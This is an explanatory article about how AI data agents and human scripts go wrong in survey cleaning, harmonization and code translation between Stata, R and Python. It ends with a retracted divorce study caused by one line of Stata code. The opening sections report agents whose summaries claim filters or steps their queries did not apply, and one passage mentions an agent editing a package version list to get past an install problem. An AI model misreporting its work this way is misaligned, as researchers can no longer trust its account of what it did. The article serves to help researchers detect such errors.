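A researcher who reads only an agent's summary may believe the agent applied a filter when it did not. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical business question about customers that excludes trial accounts. The agent reports that it left those accounts out, but the query it ran includes them.

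In R, filter() creates a new table and leaves the old one unchanged, so it is easy to write a filter that has no effect on the analysis. If a script filters the survey but does not save the result, or saves it under a new name and then runs the regression on the old table, every respondent stays in the analysis. Someone skimming the script would still find the filter there, just as the agent reported.

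Dutta and Moharir also ran a small test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models, answered 100 database questions. In one version, the model had to summarize its planned steps before writing each query. Of the 100 queries, 83 ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. By the automated checker's count, then, at least 16 queries ran but did not match what the model had reported. The true number may be lower, because the checker could flag a query that reached the same result by a different route.

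Agents have changed samples in other unrequested ways. In a 2025 case from *DAComp*, a benchmark for data agents, an agent applied only part of a selection rule and analyzed 9,073 records instead of the correct 11,838. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), an agent capped its queries at 200 and 500 rows although the question set no limit. Tools can also change the sample. Voroshilov found in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) that his test database ignored misspelled field names, so a query meant to select some records returned all of them.

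A log of the sample at each step would expose most of these errors. The software, not the agent, has to do the counting, or the log could repeat the mistake in the summary. For the commuting study, it might look like this:

| Step | Original script: rows (people) | Rewritten script: rows (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Import the survey | 3,000 (3,000) | 3,000 (3,000) |
| Keep employed people aged 18 to 64 | 2,120 (2,120) | 2,120 (2,120) |
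| Drop people who work from home | 2,000 (2,000) | 2,120 (2,120) |
| Merge in regional unemployment | 2,000 (2,000) | 2,180 (2,120) |
| Run the regression | 1,970 (1,970) | 2,147 (2,088) |

In the rewritten script, the third step removed nobody, contrary to the agent's summary. The merge then added 60 rows but no people, which suggests that one region appears twice in the unemployment file. The final sample size alone would show that the sample had changed, but not which step caused it.

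Row counts can't show whether a sample suits the research question. Yan and colleagues built a system that records row counts and other details after each operation and rejects some suspicious operations, such as a merge with no matching rule. They compared it with an existing agent on 1,054 tasks, using the same inexpensive model for both. Of the results each system delivered, 12.4% of the existing agent's had a wrong transformation of the data, compared with 3.7% of the new system's. The gap was smaller for results that used the wrong data or the wrong subset of it, at 17.6% for the existing agent and 15.6% for the new system. Software can detect that 25 rows are too many for a merge of two lists of five, but it needs the researcher's definition to determine whether people who work from home belong in a study of commuting.

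A log of counts also does not show changes that leave the totals the same, such as keeping the wrong job for 50 people. Logging the averages of a few important variables at each step would reveal that error, since average pay would fall from 30,000 to 28,800. The most direct check is to save the person and job numbers of each row that enters the regression and compare the lists from the two versions of the analysis.

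## How harmonization across waves and countries goes wrong

Questions in long-running surveys change over time, and surveys in different countries often use different questions. Researchers who pool such data have to make the answers comparable after the interviews are over, which survey methodologists call ex-post or retrospective harmonization. Most of the work is recoding and merging, and each source needs its own recode. An error in one recode affects only that wave or country, so it can look like a trend over time or a difference between countries.

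### Source variables, target variables and mapping tables

Wysmułek, Tomescu-Dubrow and Kwak (2021), in *Ex-post harmonization of cross-national survey data*, call the original variables source variables, and the comparable variable that researchers build from them the target variable. A mapping table, or crosswalk, records which source values become which target value. In the layout that IPUMS International's *Interpreting Variable Harmonization Files* describes, each row is a target value, each column is a source dataset, and all source values on a row become that row's target value. An invented table for employment might look like this:

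| Target value | Survey A, 2004 | Survey A, 2012 | Survey B, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Employed | 1 full-time, 2 part-time | 1 employee, 2 self-employed, 3 apprentice | 1 working |
| 2 Unemployed | 3 looking for work | 4 unemployed | ? |
| 3 Not in the labor force | 4 student, 5 retired or at home | 5 all others | ? |

A survey's employment variable might use code 3 for "looking for work" in 2004 and "apprentice" in 2012. A script with a separate recode for each year looks repetitive, so an agent might replace the recodes with a loop that applies the 2004 rule to both years. The 2012 apprentices would then count as unemployed, and the 2012 unemployed would count as outside the labor force if their code had that meaning in 2004.

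Survey B's code 2, "not working", covers two target values. The researcher can merge those two values for every survey, which loses information, or leave Survey B out. An agent told to produce three categories might put everyone with code 2 under "unemployed". If 60% of respondents work, 5% are looking for work and 35% are doing neither, this coding would give Survey B an unemployment rate of 40% instead of about 8%.

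*Crossmaps* (2024) notes that most software built on mapping tables treats a source value with several possible targets as a special case. If an old occupation later split in two, it appears twice in a mapping table, and merging the table with a survey gives everyone in that occupation two rows. Sometimes no official table exists. The economist Humlum, for example, had to create his own mapping between the 1988 and 2008 versions of Denmark's occupation codes (*Visualising category recoding and numeric redistributions*, 2023).

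Many projects have no mapping table. Kołczyńska, in *Combining multiple survey sources*, observes that they typically use recoding scripts, which are hard to read, modify and reuse, and proposes keeping the mappings in spreadsheets. Spreadsheets would also help a researcher who works with an agent, because a changed mapping would appear as a changed cell. Fortier, Raina and colleagues (2016), in *Maelstrom Research guidelines for rigorous retrospective data harmonization*, asked 34 health research projects to describe the steps they took. Only four mentioned validating the harmonized data and five mentioned documenting the process, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

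The surveys' documentation can also be wrong. *Identification of Processing Errors in Cross-national Surveys* (Oleksiyenko, Wysmulek and Vangeli, 2016) compared the codebooks, the labels stored in the data files and the data themselves for 688 source variables from 89 survey waves. It found 153 errors, affecting 20% of the variables. For trust in parliament, one Asian Barometer codebook gives 1 as "a great deal of trust" and 4 as "none at all", but the labels in the data file reverse this order. The 1995 Latinobarómetro codebook lists six age groups, but the file contains ages in years.

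An agent that reads only the Asian Barometer codebook would code trust in the opposite direction from one that reads only the data file's labels. Both could cite official documentation, and whichever was right would be right by luck. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026), on the use of language models to harmonize two sets of schizophrenia data, argues that a model can give a plausible label that the evidence does not support, and that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish such a guess from a well-supported mapping.

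### How coarse to make the categories

A target variable can only be as detailed as its sources allow. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from many British cohort studies, offers ethnicity in six, five or two categories (*Understanding the harmonisation of LPS ethnic group variables*). The six-category version separates South Asian from other Asian people, the five-category version merges them, and the two-category version has only "White" and "All other ethnic groups". Some studies are available only in the two-category version, so an analysis that includes them has to use two categories for everyone.

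Nobody can recover the six categories from the two. Granda and Blasczyk (2016), in *Data Harmonization*, accept that some loss may be unavoidable, and advise researchers to keep a way back to the original data so that every conversion can be reversed. An agent that overwrites the source variable to save memory or shorten the script makes the conversion irreversible.

Some source categories don't fit neatly into any target category. One study has a category for East African Asians, which UK LLC maps to "Other Asian". Many people in this group have family roots in India, so an agent could reasonably choose "South Asian" instead. This choice would not affect the five-category version, but it would change who is in two groups in the six-category version.

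Researchers also choose how similar two measurements must be before they can share a target variable. In an example from Fortier and colleagues, a body weight variable that accepts both measured and self-reported weights can include more studies than one that requires measurement. But people tend to understate their weight, so self-reports would make a country look thinner relative to one where weight was measured. For education, Wysmułek and colleagues describe a scheme by Silke Schneider that records the lowest and highest levels an ambiguous category could cover, so the researcher does not have to pick one level.

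Combining attitude scales of different lengths also requires choosing a conversion formula. Suppose Country A's survey measures trust from 1 to 4, Country B's measures it from 0 to 10, and the researcher wants both on 0 to 10. Subtracting 1, dividing by 3 and multiplying by 10 turns Country A's answers into 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. Dividing by 4 and multiplying by 10 turns them into 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. If Country A's respondents are spread evenly over the four answers, their average is 5 by the first formula and 6.25 by the second. If Country B's average is 5.5, the formula determines which country appears more trusting. The first formula is clearly better here because it gives the lowest answer the value 0 in both countries, but the second also returns numbers between 0 and 10.

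Within Country A, the two versions are perfectly correlated, so checking one country at a time would not reveal the difference. Real data show a milder form of this pattern. The sociologist Irina Tomescu-Dubrow reports on two ways of harmonizing answers about trust, one that converts them to an 11-point scale and one based on how they are distributed in each survey. The two versions had an average correlation of 0.985 within a survey, but only 0.881 across 1,721 pooled surveys. The choice of method therefore matters most for comparisons between countries or years, which are usually the reason for pooling the data.

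### Which wave wins

Panel surveys often ask for the same fact more than once and get different answers, so the pipeline needs a wave-priority rule for which answer to keep. Official datasets use different rules, sometimes within one survey. Understanding Society, a large British household panel, has two ethnicity variables, one that prioritizes a person's earliest report and one that prioritizes the latest, according to its *Ethnic group incorp. all waves, codings, modes and bhps*. A Harvard guide to school records, SDP's *Step 2 college going data cleaning task*, uses the most common answer, and the most recent if there is a tie. A tutorial on English school data, ECHILD's *Guide 4*, also uses the most common answer over a range of school years, but describes its choices as "more or less arbitrary".

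Take one person in a four-wave survey:

| Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | First non-missing answer | Latest non-missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Mixed | Mixed | Black African | Mixed | Black African |

In R, the difference can be as small as the order of the variable names in a command. The coalesce() function from dplyr keeps the first non-missing value in the order the variables are listed. Listing the waves from 1 to 4 gives "Mixed", and listing them from 4 to 1 gives "Black African". An agent can also change the order unintentionally if it collects the variable names automatically and sorts them alphabetically, which puts wave 10 before wave 2.

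One rule for choosing between a person's answers from different waves is unlikely to suit every variable. The earliest report of ethnicity cannot reflect anything that happened later, but a parent may have given it. The latest answer is the natural choice for highest qualification, since the first might date from when the person was 14. If an agent shortens the script by replacing 20 separate blocks of code with one function that always takes the first answer, people with degrees may appear to have none.

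Conflicting answers about ethnicity are uncommon overall but frequent in some groups. *Differences in the quality of ethnicity data reported by individuals and third parties* (2021), from the UK government's Race Disparity Unit, cites research in which 4% of people reported a different ethnicity in the 2011 UK census than in 2001. It also examines survey answers from children aged 10 to 15. About one in 10 changed their reported ethnicity at least once, including 7% of those who had ever answered "White British" and 94% of those who had ever answered "Black Other". The survey figures describe only the children surveyed, not the whole population.

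A small number of changed answers can therefore have a large effect on a small group. Suppose a panel has 900 people who first report being White and earn an average of £500 a week, and 100 who first report being Mixed and earn an average of £400. Later, 30 of the White group report being Mixed and 10 of the Mixed group report being White. If these 40 people, 4% of the panel, earn the average of the group they started in, the gap in average pay between the groups is £100 under the "first answer" rule and about £74 under the "latest answer" rule.

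### Keeping kinds of missing answer apart

Surveys record why an answer is missing because the reasons call for different treatment. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people about their weekly earnings. 700 report earnings that average £500, 200 have no job, so the question does not apply to them, and 100 refuse to answer. A researcher who wants average earnings among all adults should count the 200 as zero and leave out the 100, which gives about £389. Treating all 300 as missing gives £500, and treating them all as zero gives £350. Once a script merges "not applicable" and "refused" into one code, nobody can compute the first figure from the new file.

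A single rule for missing codes can fail across surveys as well as across variables. CLS's *Next Steps* explains that the Next Steps study, which has followed young people in England since they were 14, generally uses negative numbers for missing answers. But the British Election Study's *How are missing/not applicable/don't know responses dealt with?* gives 9999 as the survey's code for "don't know".

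The order of steps also matters. For example, a woman joins a panel at wave 2 and misses wave 3. The researcher wants one variable for sex that uses each person's first non-missing answer, with -9 for anyone whose sex is unknown.

| Order of steps | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the waves, then fill remaining blanks with -9 | blank | 2 (female) | blank | 2 (female) |
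| Fill blanks with -9, then combine the waves | -9 | 2 (female) | -9 | -9 (unknown) |

R treats a blank as missing but -9 as an ordinary number, so the second script accepts -9 as the wave 1 value and does not check later waves. Everyone who was absent from wave 1 loses their recorded sex, and a later regression drops them. If the survey recruited extra members of ethnic minorities in later waves, as some panels do, the loss would not be random.

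The missing codes can do even more damage under a "latest answer" rule. Understanding Society normally asks about ethnicity only at a person's first interview. Its *Ethnic group* page shows that 92% of people in one later wave have the code -8, meaning "inapplicable". A script that took the latest code without first setting -8 to missing would discard the real answers of most of the sample. A simple table of the result would expose this error, whereas the loss of a few hundred late joiners is easy to overlook.

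A harmonization package on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, attaches the original variable names, codes and labels to each harmonized variable. GESIS's *Trust, but verify* recommends adding separate variables that record how the sources differed and how the researchers harmonized them. But an agent that later converts a labeled variable to plain numbers can delete the attached information in a single command.

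### The Next Steps benchmark

Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, tested whether agents could do this kind of work on Next Steps. The team, led from University College London, was interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, because data agreements often forbid researchers from sending individual records to an outside company. This rules out most commercial agents.

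The benchmark has 20 tasks that together require 102 variables, such as ethnicity, household income and housing tenure. Experienced cohort researchers had already built these variables from six waves of data, and a colleague had reviewed their code. The agent received the raw files, a description of every variable and code, and detailed instructions, including the logic for deriving each variable. It then wrote and ran R scripts without human help and revised them when they failed. Each of eight models attempted every task three times.

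A program compared the agent's data with the human-made data cell by cell. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched exactly. Continuous variables had to match almost perfectly. An attempt at a task counted as fully complete only if every variable passed.

| Model | Requested variables created | Created variables that were correct | Attempts fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
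| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 86.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 99.3% | 82.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 98.0% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 95.4% | 55.1% | 38.3% |

The table leaves out three models with intermediate results and Gemma 4 E4B, which could not follow the format the agent software required. Gemma produced no valid output, so its failure was easy to notice. Ministral, the weakest of the other seven models, created nearly all the variables it was asked for, but only a little over half of them were correct. A researcher who checked only that the variables existed would have seen little difference between Ministral and the best model.

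All seven models completed the language and region tasks on every attempt, and they did almost as well on sex, ethnicity and body mass index (BMI). None ever completed the housing tenure task. The hardest operations included applying different rules to different waves, reducing many categories to a few, and calculating one variable from several others. Tasks with longer prompts had lower completion rates (correlation -0.75). Descriptions of variables and codes made up most of each prompt, so this probably reflects the complexity of the data as well as the difficulty of reading a long text.

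### What the errors did to regressions

Nixon and colleagues then ran six simple regressions on the human-made data and on the data from the best and worst models. Three compared incomes at age 32 between two groups, and three compared BMI. Gemma's data gave the same coefficients as the human-made data in all six. Ministral's gave the same coefficients in only two, for BMI by ethnicity and BMI by paid work. The other four were:

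| Outcome and comparison | Human-made data (95% confidence interval) | Ministral's data (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Income (£), White and Black African | 54.2 (-6.0 to 114) | 165 (106 to 224) |
| Income (£), in paid work at 19 and others | -38.6 (-64.2 to -12.2) | 10.6 (-14.8 to 36.0) |
| Income (£), male and female | 46.1 (25.4 to 66.8) | 38.0 (17.1 to 58.9) |
| BMI, male and female | -0.68 (-1.02 to -0.33) | -0.66 (-1.01 to -0.31) |

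The income error arose because Ministral used the code 1 instead of -1 for some people to whom the question did not apply, so the regressions treated them as having an income. The estimated ethnic gap tripled and became statistically significant, while the negative association with early paid work disappeared.

When Ministral built the sex variable, it filled in missing codes before combining the waves, the same mistake as in the earlier example. This made sex missing for some people whose sex was known but rarely confused men with women, so the BMI result barely changed. In both cases the scripts ran without warnings and the variables looked plausible.

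Gemma's perfect score on the regressions is only limited reassurance. The regressions used five variables, and Gemma had completed the tasks for all five on every attempt, so there was little reason to expect different coefficients. The regressions did not use housing tenure or the young people's own education, two tasks that Gemma never completed.

### What a 95% threshold can hide

A variable can match in 95% of cells and still be useless for a particular question. If 40 of 1,000 people are Mixed and an agent codes all of them as White, the variable matches in 96% of cells and passes, even though the data no longer contain a Mixed group. Using the latest ethnicity instead of the first would also pass if it changed 4% of values, as in the earlier example where the pay gap shrank by a quarter. So would an income variable recorded in bands if 4% of people had a false value.

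Nixon and colleagues found that similar numbers of variables passed when the threshold for matching cells was between 80% and 95%, but far fewer passed when every cell had to match. Many of the variables that passed at the lower thresholds must therefore have contained some cells that differed from the human-made data. These variables were not necessarily all wrong, because a different code for the same kind of missing answer also counts as a mismatch.

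Missing answers accounted for much of the disagreement. When the team left them out of the comparison, the share of correct variables rose from 86.2% to 94.4% for Gemma and from 55.1% to 80.5% for Ministral. Some of these differences would not affect a regression that drops missing values. But Ministral's income error also began with a missing-value code, so leaving missing answers out of the score could hide the most damaging kind of mistake.

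### Brief prompts and stronger models

The detailed instructions told the agent how to derive each variable, including how to handle missing answers. The team also tried brief prompts that gave only the required variables and their categories, such as a request for one consolidated variable for sex. With the brief prompts, Gemma's share of correct variables fell from 86.2% to 63.1%, its share of fully completed attempts fell from 75% to 48.3%, and no model fully completed more than half of its attempts.

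Some of the drop reflects analytic choices rather than errors, since an agent without instructions has to decide which wave takes precedence and which codes to use. With brief prompts, 76.5% of Gemma's variables were correct when the comparison left out missing answers. Nixon and colleagues expect people to use brief prompts to get a first draft and then check it.

The benchmark did not test the strongest agents. The team chose models with 8 to 35 billion parameters so that they could run on laptops or a single graphics card. Each ran in a simple agent program with no second agent to review the code. Performance generally rose with size, and newer models did better even at the same size. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fully completed 73.3% of its attempts, compared with 61.7% for its predecessor. Larger commercial models would probably make fewer mistakes like the lost minus sign, but they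 would still have to guess which wave should take precedence if the prompt did not specify it.

These smaller models may be the only agents available to researchers whose data cannot leave a secure computer, so the results apply directly to those researchers. However, the human-written scripts are public, so a model trained on them could score better on Next Steps than on a survey whose cleaning code nobody has published.

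## Translating code between Stata, R and Python

Researchers ask agents to translate scripts because a coauthor prefers another language or a license has expired. The translation then replaces the original, unlike when researchers rewrite an analysis in a second language to check it. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six models 40 tasks in Stata, R and Python. The language mattered less for agents than for chatbots, which did not run their code. But an agent that replaces each command with its closest counterpart can still change the result, and running the script does not expose a line that both languages accept but interpret differently.

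### One income rule, three answers

Suppose that 30 of 100 people earn above 50,000, 60 earn less and 10 have no recorded income. An earlier line has already set any sentinel codes to missing. The researcher wants the share of people who earn above 50,000:

```
* Stata
generate high = income > 50000
summarize high                  // mean: 0.40

# R
high <- income > 50000
mean(high, na.rm = TRUE)        # 0.333

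# Python, with pandas
high = df["income"] > 50000
high.mean()                     # 0.30
```

Stata treats a missing value as larger than any number, as Gould explains in *Logical expressions and missing values*, so it counts the 10 people with missing incomes as high earners. R returns NA ("not available") for them, and "na.rm = TRUE" drops them, which leaves 30 out of 90. In pandas, Python's main package for tables of data, the ordinary missing value is NaN ("not a number"). A greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so pandas counts them as not earning above 50,000.

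Among the people who reported an income, 33.3% earned above 50,000. The 40% figure would be right if all 10 people with no recorded income earned above 50,000, and the 30% figure would be right if none of them did. The choice of language can also reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose the 100 people are men, and that among 100 women 25 earn above 50,000, 50 earn less and 25 have no recorded income. The R code gives 33.3% for both groups. In Stata, the share for women is 10 points higher than for men (50% against 40%), and in pandas it is 5 points lower (25% against 30%).

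Gould recommends adding "if income < ." to the Stata line, which leaves the flag missing when income is missing. Cox and Schechter, in the *Stata Journal*, also advise marking a flag as missing when nobody knows whether the condition is true. In pandas, `df["income"].dropna().gt(50000).mean()` gives 33.3%. An agent that translates the faulty Stata line into the R code above also fixes the error, but the researcher still needs to know why a published 40% has become 33.3%.

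Filters follow the same rules, with a further twist when the script reverses the condition:

| Rule | Stata | R, using filter() | pandas, ordinary missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if income is above 50,000 | 40 people | 30 people | 30 people |
| Keep if not (income above 50,000) | 60 people | 60 people | 70 people |

Conditions with two parts are harder to predict. R returns NA only if the missing part could change the answer, according to the R documentation quoted in Data and the World's *Booleans & NAs*. Suppose the flag also requires a job, all 30 high earners have one, and 4 of the 10 people with no recorded income do not. R returns false for those 4 and NA for the other 6, so it reports 30 out of 94, or 31.9%. Stata reports 36% and pandas still reports 30%.

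The pandas figure of 30% still holds for an ordinary numeric column in version 3.1, released in October 2026. But the same line gives 33.3% for a "nullable" column, whose missing value behaves "as in the R language", according to note.nkmk.me's *Missing values in pandas (nan, None, pd.NA)*. An agent can therefore change the answer by setting an option in the import command, far from the line that makes the flag.

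### Merges and missing keys

The default merge differs between languages too. An example in StataCorp's *merge* combines ages for people 1, 2 and 5 with weights for people 1, 2 and 4. Stata keeps unmatched rows from both files and returns four people. The merge() functions in R and pandas keep only matches by default, so a literal translation returns two.

If the two files being merged share a column that is not an identifier, such as sex, Stata keeps the first file's values. Unless the script names the columns to match on, pandas matches on every shared column and so drops anyone whose recorded sex differs between the files.

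Many-to-many merges change even more. If a household has three rows in one file and two in the other, Stata's "merge m:m" returns three rows, while R and pandas return all six combinations. StataCorp calls the command "a bad idea", so an agent that finds it in an old script should ask what the merge was for instead of looking for an equivalent.

Stata, R and Python all match a missing key with another missing key, but SQL, the standard language for querying databases, does not. dplyr's *mutate-joins* documents an option, na_matches = "never", that makes R treat missing keys as SQL does. Translating code between R and SQL therefore changes which rows match unless the R script sets this option. A missing key cannot identify anyone, so the *Journal of Political Economy* Data Editor's guide, *Merges and Joins* (2026), tells researchers to look for missing keys before they merge.

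DataScience+'s *In R, a missing value is a join key*, a post that Anthropic's Claude wrote without human editing, uses real data to join a table of life expectancy to one of median age. The life expectancy table has 261 rows, 15 of them for groups of countries, which have no country code. When the median age table had five rows with no code, R paired each of the 15 with all five and returned 321 rows, with a warning. When it had only one such row, R returned the expected 261 rows without a warning, but gave all 15 groups, including the least developed countries, the median age of the more developed regions, 41.6 years.

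Stata's "m:1" merge would have stopped in the first case, because five rows in the second table share a key that should be unique. pandas runs the same check only if validate="many_to_one" is set. Neither check catches the second case, because the key there is unique.

Stata users may have prevented such matches in a way that translating the code to Python undoes. Stata has 27 missing values, written "." and ".a" to ".z", and they do not match each other. Nichols (2007), in *-collapse- and -merge-*, suggests changing "." to ".a" in one file so that its missing keys match nothing in the other. By default, pandas reads all 27 as the same missing value, so the keys match again.

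All of these differences can change the estimate, because they change who is in the data or what value a person receives.

### Labels and category codes

R stores a categorical variable as a factor, which is a list of labels with a position number for each. Converting a factor directly to numbers returns the positions. If a file records years of schooling as the text "8", "12" and "16", R sorts the labels as text, in the order "12", "16", "8". People with 8 years of schooling then get the value 3, those with 12 get 1 and those with 16 get 2.

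Suppose the three groups are equally large and earn an average of 300, 400 and 500 a week. Each additional year of schooling goes with 25 more in weekly earnings, but the slope after the faulty conversion is -50. Converting the factor to text and then to numbers avoids the problem. The corresponding command in pandas, cat.codes, numbers categories from 0 and gives a missing answer the code -1, which a later regression will treat as a real value.

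Labels can also stop a recode from working. In a sample of the American Community Survey used in *Missing Data*, an online Python tutorial, 57,843 people have the employment status "n/a". Suppose a Stata script removes them by their number, 0. When pandas opens a Stata file, it replaces numbers with their labels by default, so a translated line that checks for 0 matches nobody and raises no error. The calculated share of people with jobs would then be 46.6% instead of 57.0%.

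### Quantiles, ties and sort order

Stata calculates percentiles differently from R and pandas by default. For ten incomes of 10, 20, ..., 100, Stata gives a 75th percentile of 80, while R and pandas interpolate and give 77.5. If the script defines high earners as people above that percentile, two people qualify in Stata and three in R or pandas. In a large sample with few repeated values, the cutoff might move by a fraction of a percent and reclassify one person. The difference matters more when a script calculates percentiles separately within small regions or occupations. R offers nine percentile definitions, and "type = 2" reproduces Stata's.

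Tied values matter even in large samples. Stata's xtile command, which divides people into groups such as income fifths, keeps people with equal incomes together. The dplyr function ntile() in R makes the groups as equal in size as possible, so it may split people with equal incomes according to their order in the file. If many people report an income of exactly 30,000, replacing xtile with ntile() can change the estimate for each group.

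Ties also matter when a script keeps each person's first row. R's default sort leaves tied rows in their original order, Stata's orders them randomly, and the default sort in pandas does not guarantee their order. Translating a Stata script into R can therefore replace a random choice of row with a fixed one. This makes the result reproducible, but keeping the tied row that comes first in the file is no better justified than keeping a random one.

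The pandas command first() returns the first non-missing value in each column, not the first row. If a person's first row lists a teacher with no wage and the second lists a driver with a wage of 500, the command returns a teacher with a wage of 500.

### Random numbers

A random seed is a number that lets a program repeat the same sequence of random draws. Stata, R and Python produce different draws from the same seed because they use different generators or turn the generator's output into draws differently. Even with the same seed and software, a script that randomly assigns people to groups will put different people in each group if an agent sorts the file first.

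For a bootstrap, which estimates a standard error by repeatedly resampling the data, a new sequence of random numbers doesn't change the main estimate but slightly changes the standard error. The typical relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of twice the number of resamples, or 5% with 200 resamples and 0.7% with 10,000. If the script uses random numbers to draw a subsample, fill in missing answers or break ties in matching, the main estimate changes too.

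A researcher can check whether a difference comes from the random draws by running the original script with 20 other seeds. If the translated result lies well outside the range of those results, something besides the random numbers has changed. If the original script's results range from significant to insignificant, the finding depended on the seed before the translation.

### Dropped groups and standard errors

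Many studies compare each person with themselves at another time by giving everyone a separate constant, called a fixed effect. People observed only once add no information to this comparison. The Stata add-on reghdfe drops them by default, while the R package fixest keeps them in an ordinary linear model.

Suppose a regression estimates a separate constant for each person, and 500 people appear twice while another 500 appear once. A program that drops the people who appear once reports 1,000 observations, and one that keeps them reports 1,500. Both give the same slope and the same conventional standard error. The larger sample has 500 more observations but also 500 more constants to estimate, so both regressions have 499 degrees of freedom when there is one slope. Standard errors that allow for correlation within groups can differ, because their corrections depend on the numbers of observations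 and groups. A table of average characteristics will also differ if it uses the regression sample.

Small-sample corrections change the standard errors but not the estimate. Stata's "robust" option and the vcovHC() function in R's sandwich package both allow for unequal variance, but their default corrections differ. Suppose a regression has 50 observations and 5 coefficients, and every observation has equal leverage, meaning equal potential to influence the fit. If Stata gives a standard error of 0.50, the R function gives about 0.53. An estimate of 1.03 is then significant at the 5% level in Stata but not in R. With 5,000 observations, the standard errors would differ by only 0.05%.

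Two programs can also compute the same standard error but different p-values. In the same small regression, Stata uses the t distribution, so an estimate twice its standard error has a p-value of 0.052. Python's statsmodels package uses the normal distribution by default for robust standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.046.

### When a package changes and the script does not

An update can have the same effect as a translation. pandas' *What’s new in 3.0.0* (2026) announced that "chained assignment", a common way of changing selected values, would stop working. This line replaces a sentinel code:

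```
df["income"][df["income"] == 999996] = np.nan
```

In earlier versions it normally changed the table, but since version 3.0 it changes only a temporary copy. In the earlier example with 40 missing incomes, the average would nearly double with no edit to the script. The software issues a warning but keeps running, so the researcher may never learn of the warning if an agent reads the output and reports only that the script finished.

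Since the same release, pandas leaves out categories with no rows when it groups data, unless the user asks for them. If three regions have 4, 2 and 0 cases, the average per region rises from 2 to 3. Converting dates to integers can also give numbers 1,000 times smaller than before, which makes a slope 1,000 times larger without affecting its significance.

pandas' *What’s new in 3.1.0* (2026) describes both harmless and serious changes. A faster method of adding numbers may alter the last few digits of group totals and averages. But columns of zero-padded codes that a script imports as categories now lose their leading zeros, so region "01" becomes 1 and may no longer match the same region in another file.

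Researchers can keep updates from changing their results by recording the exact version of every package and reinstalling those versions later. In Stata, they can also declare a version number in the script, which makes most built-in commands behave as they did in that release, although they need to save copies of add-on packages separately. These steps prevent most cases in which the same code and data give a different answer a year later.

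Pinning the version of one package doesn't guarantee the same results. According to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.1* (2026), a bug made merges match missing text keys with real ones, but only on Windows with version 21 of another package, pyarrow. Two researchers with the same version of pandas could therefore have had different samples. Pinning a version also preserves its bugs. Some builds of numexpr 2.14.1, which pandas used to speed up arithmetic, intermittently returned wrong results, such as a column of zeros, without an error. A list of versions also doesn't help if an agent edits it to get past an installation problem, or moves the analysis to a language with different defaults.

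The pandas developers advise upgrading to version 2.3 and clearing its warnings before installing 3.0. Researchers should update packages and edit the script in separate steps so they can tell which step changed a result.

### Numerical difference or changed choice?

The size of a difference between results does not show what kind of difference it is. Alizadeh and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex a published study's data, model and results, but not its Stata code. Two of five runs reproduced at least 95.8% of the numbers exactly, and the other three reproduced almost none. They thought it plausible that the successful runs had recovered Stata's estimation routine and rounding, while the others had written Python versions that were consistent but different.

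A difference between two versions is numerical if both use the same people, values and formulas, and the gap shrinks when the calculation is more precise, for example with more digits, a stricter stopping rule or more random draws. If the gap remains, the versions apply different rules. For example, a share may be 30% in one version and 33.3% in the other because the first counts people with no recorded income and the second leaves them out. Two corrections to a standard error are also different rules, even if they change only the third decimal place. The researcher should choose between them and report the choice.

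Numerical differences are harmless only if they don't change a decision in a later step. If a script selects regions with an average score above 0.2, a change in the last digit may determine whether it selects a region whose true average is exactly 0.2. The researcher should therefore compare the selected regions as well as the averages.

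## Coding errors in published research

Researchers made mistakes like these in their own scripts long before coding agents existed. Corrections and retractions show how some of these mistakes affected published findings, and audits give a rough idea of how common such mistakes are.

### Dropouts counted as divorces

In March 2015, the sociologists Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham published a study of 2,701 marriages in the *Journal of Health and Social Behavior*. They used the Health and Retirement Study, a panel survey of Americans over 50, to test whether couples were more likely to divorce after one spouse developed cancer, heart disease, lung disease or a stroke. They reported that the risk rose when the wife fell ill but not when the husband did. The *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mail*, among others, covered the finding.

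Four months later they retracted the paper because of one line of Stata code, which appears in Retraction Watch's *To our horror* (2015). With simpler variable names, the published and corrected lines are:

```
* Published
replace event = 1 if own_change != 0 | spouse_change != 0

* Corrected
replace event = 1 if (own_change != 0 | spouse_change != 0) ///
    & own_change != . & spouse_change != .
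```

The first line records an event if the change in either spouse's marital status is anything other than zero. Stata stores a missing value for this change when people have left the survey. It treats a missing value as different from zero, so the line recorded an event for these people and the analysis counted them as divorced. The corrected line also requires both values to exist. A literal translation into pandas would repeat the error, because an ordinary missing value there also counts as different from zero.

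The corrected figures, in Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015), describe a very different set of marriages:

| What happened to the marriage | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in divorce | 32% | 6% |
| Continued to the last interview | 44% | 34% |
| Unknown, because a spouse missed an interview | Under 1% | 35% |

In the corrected data, the other 24% of marriages ended when a spouse died.

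I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown of Bowling Green State University noticed the problem because they were studying divorce after age 50 with the same survey. They had estimated that 5% of the sample had divorced, so they asked Karraker about the 32%. She sent them her script the same day, and they found the faulty line. Senior scholars who commented on drafts, conference audiences, and peer reviewers in several rounds had all missed the error before publication, probably because few of them had seen the script or had another estimate to compare with the 32%.

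With the line corrected, Karraker and Latham found no difference between wives' and husbands' illnesses when they pooled the four conditions, but they did find one for heart problems at the 5% significance level. This is weak evidence, because four tests at that level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive if they are independent.

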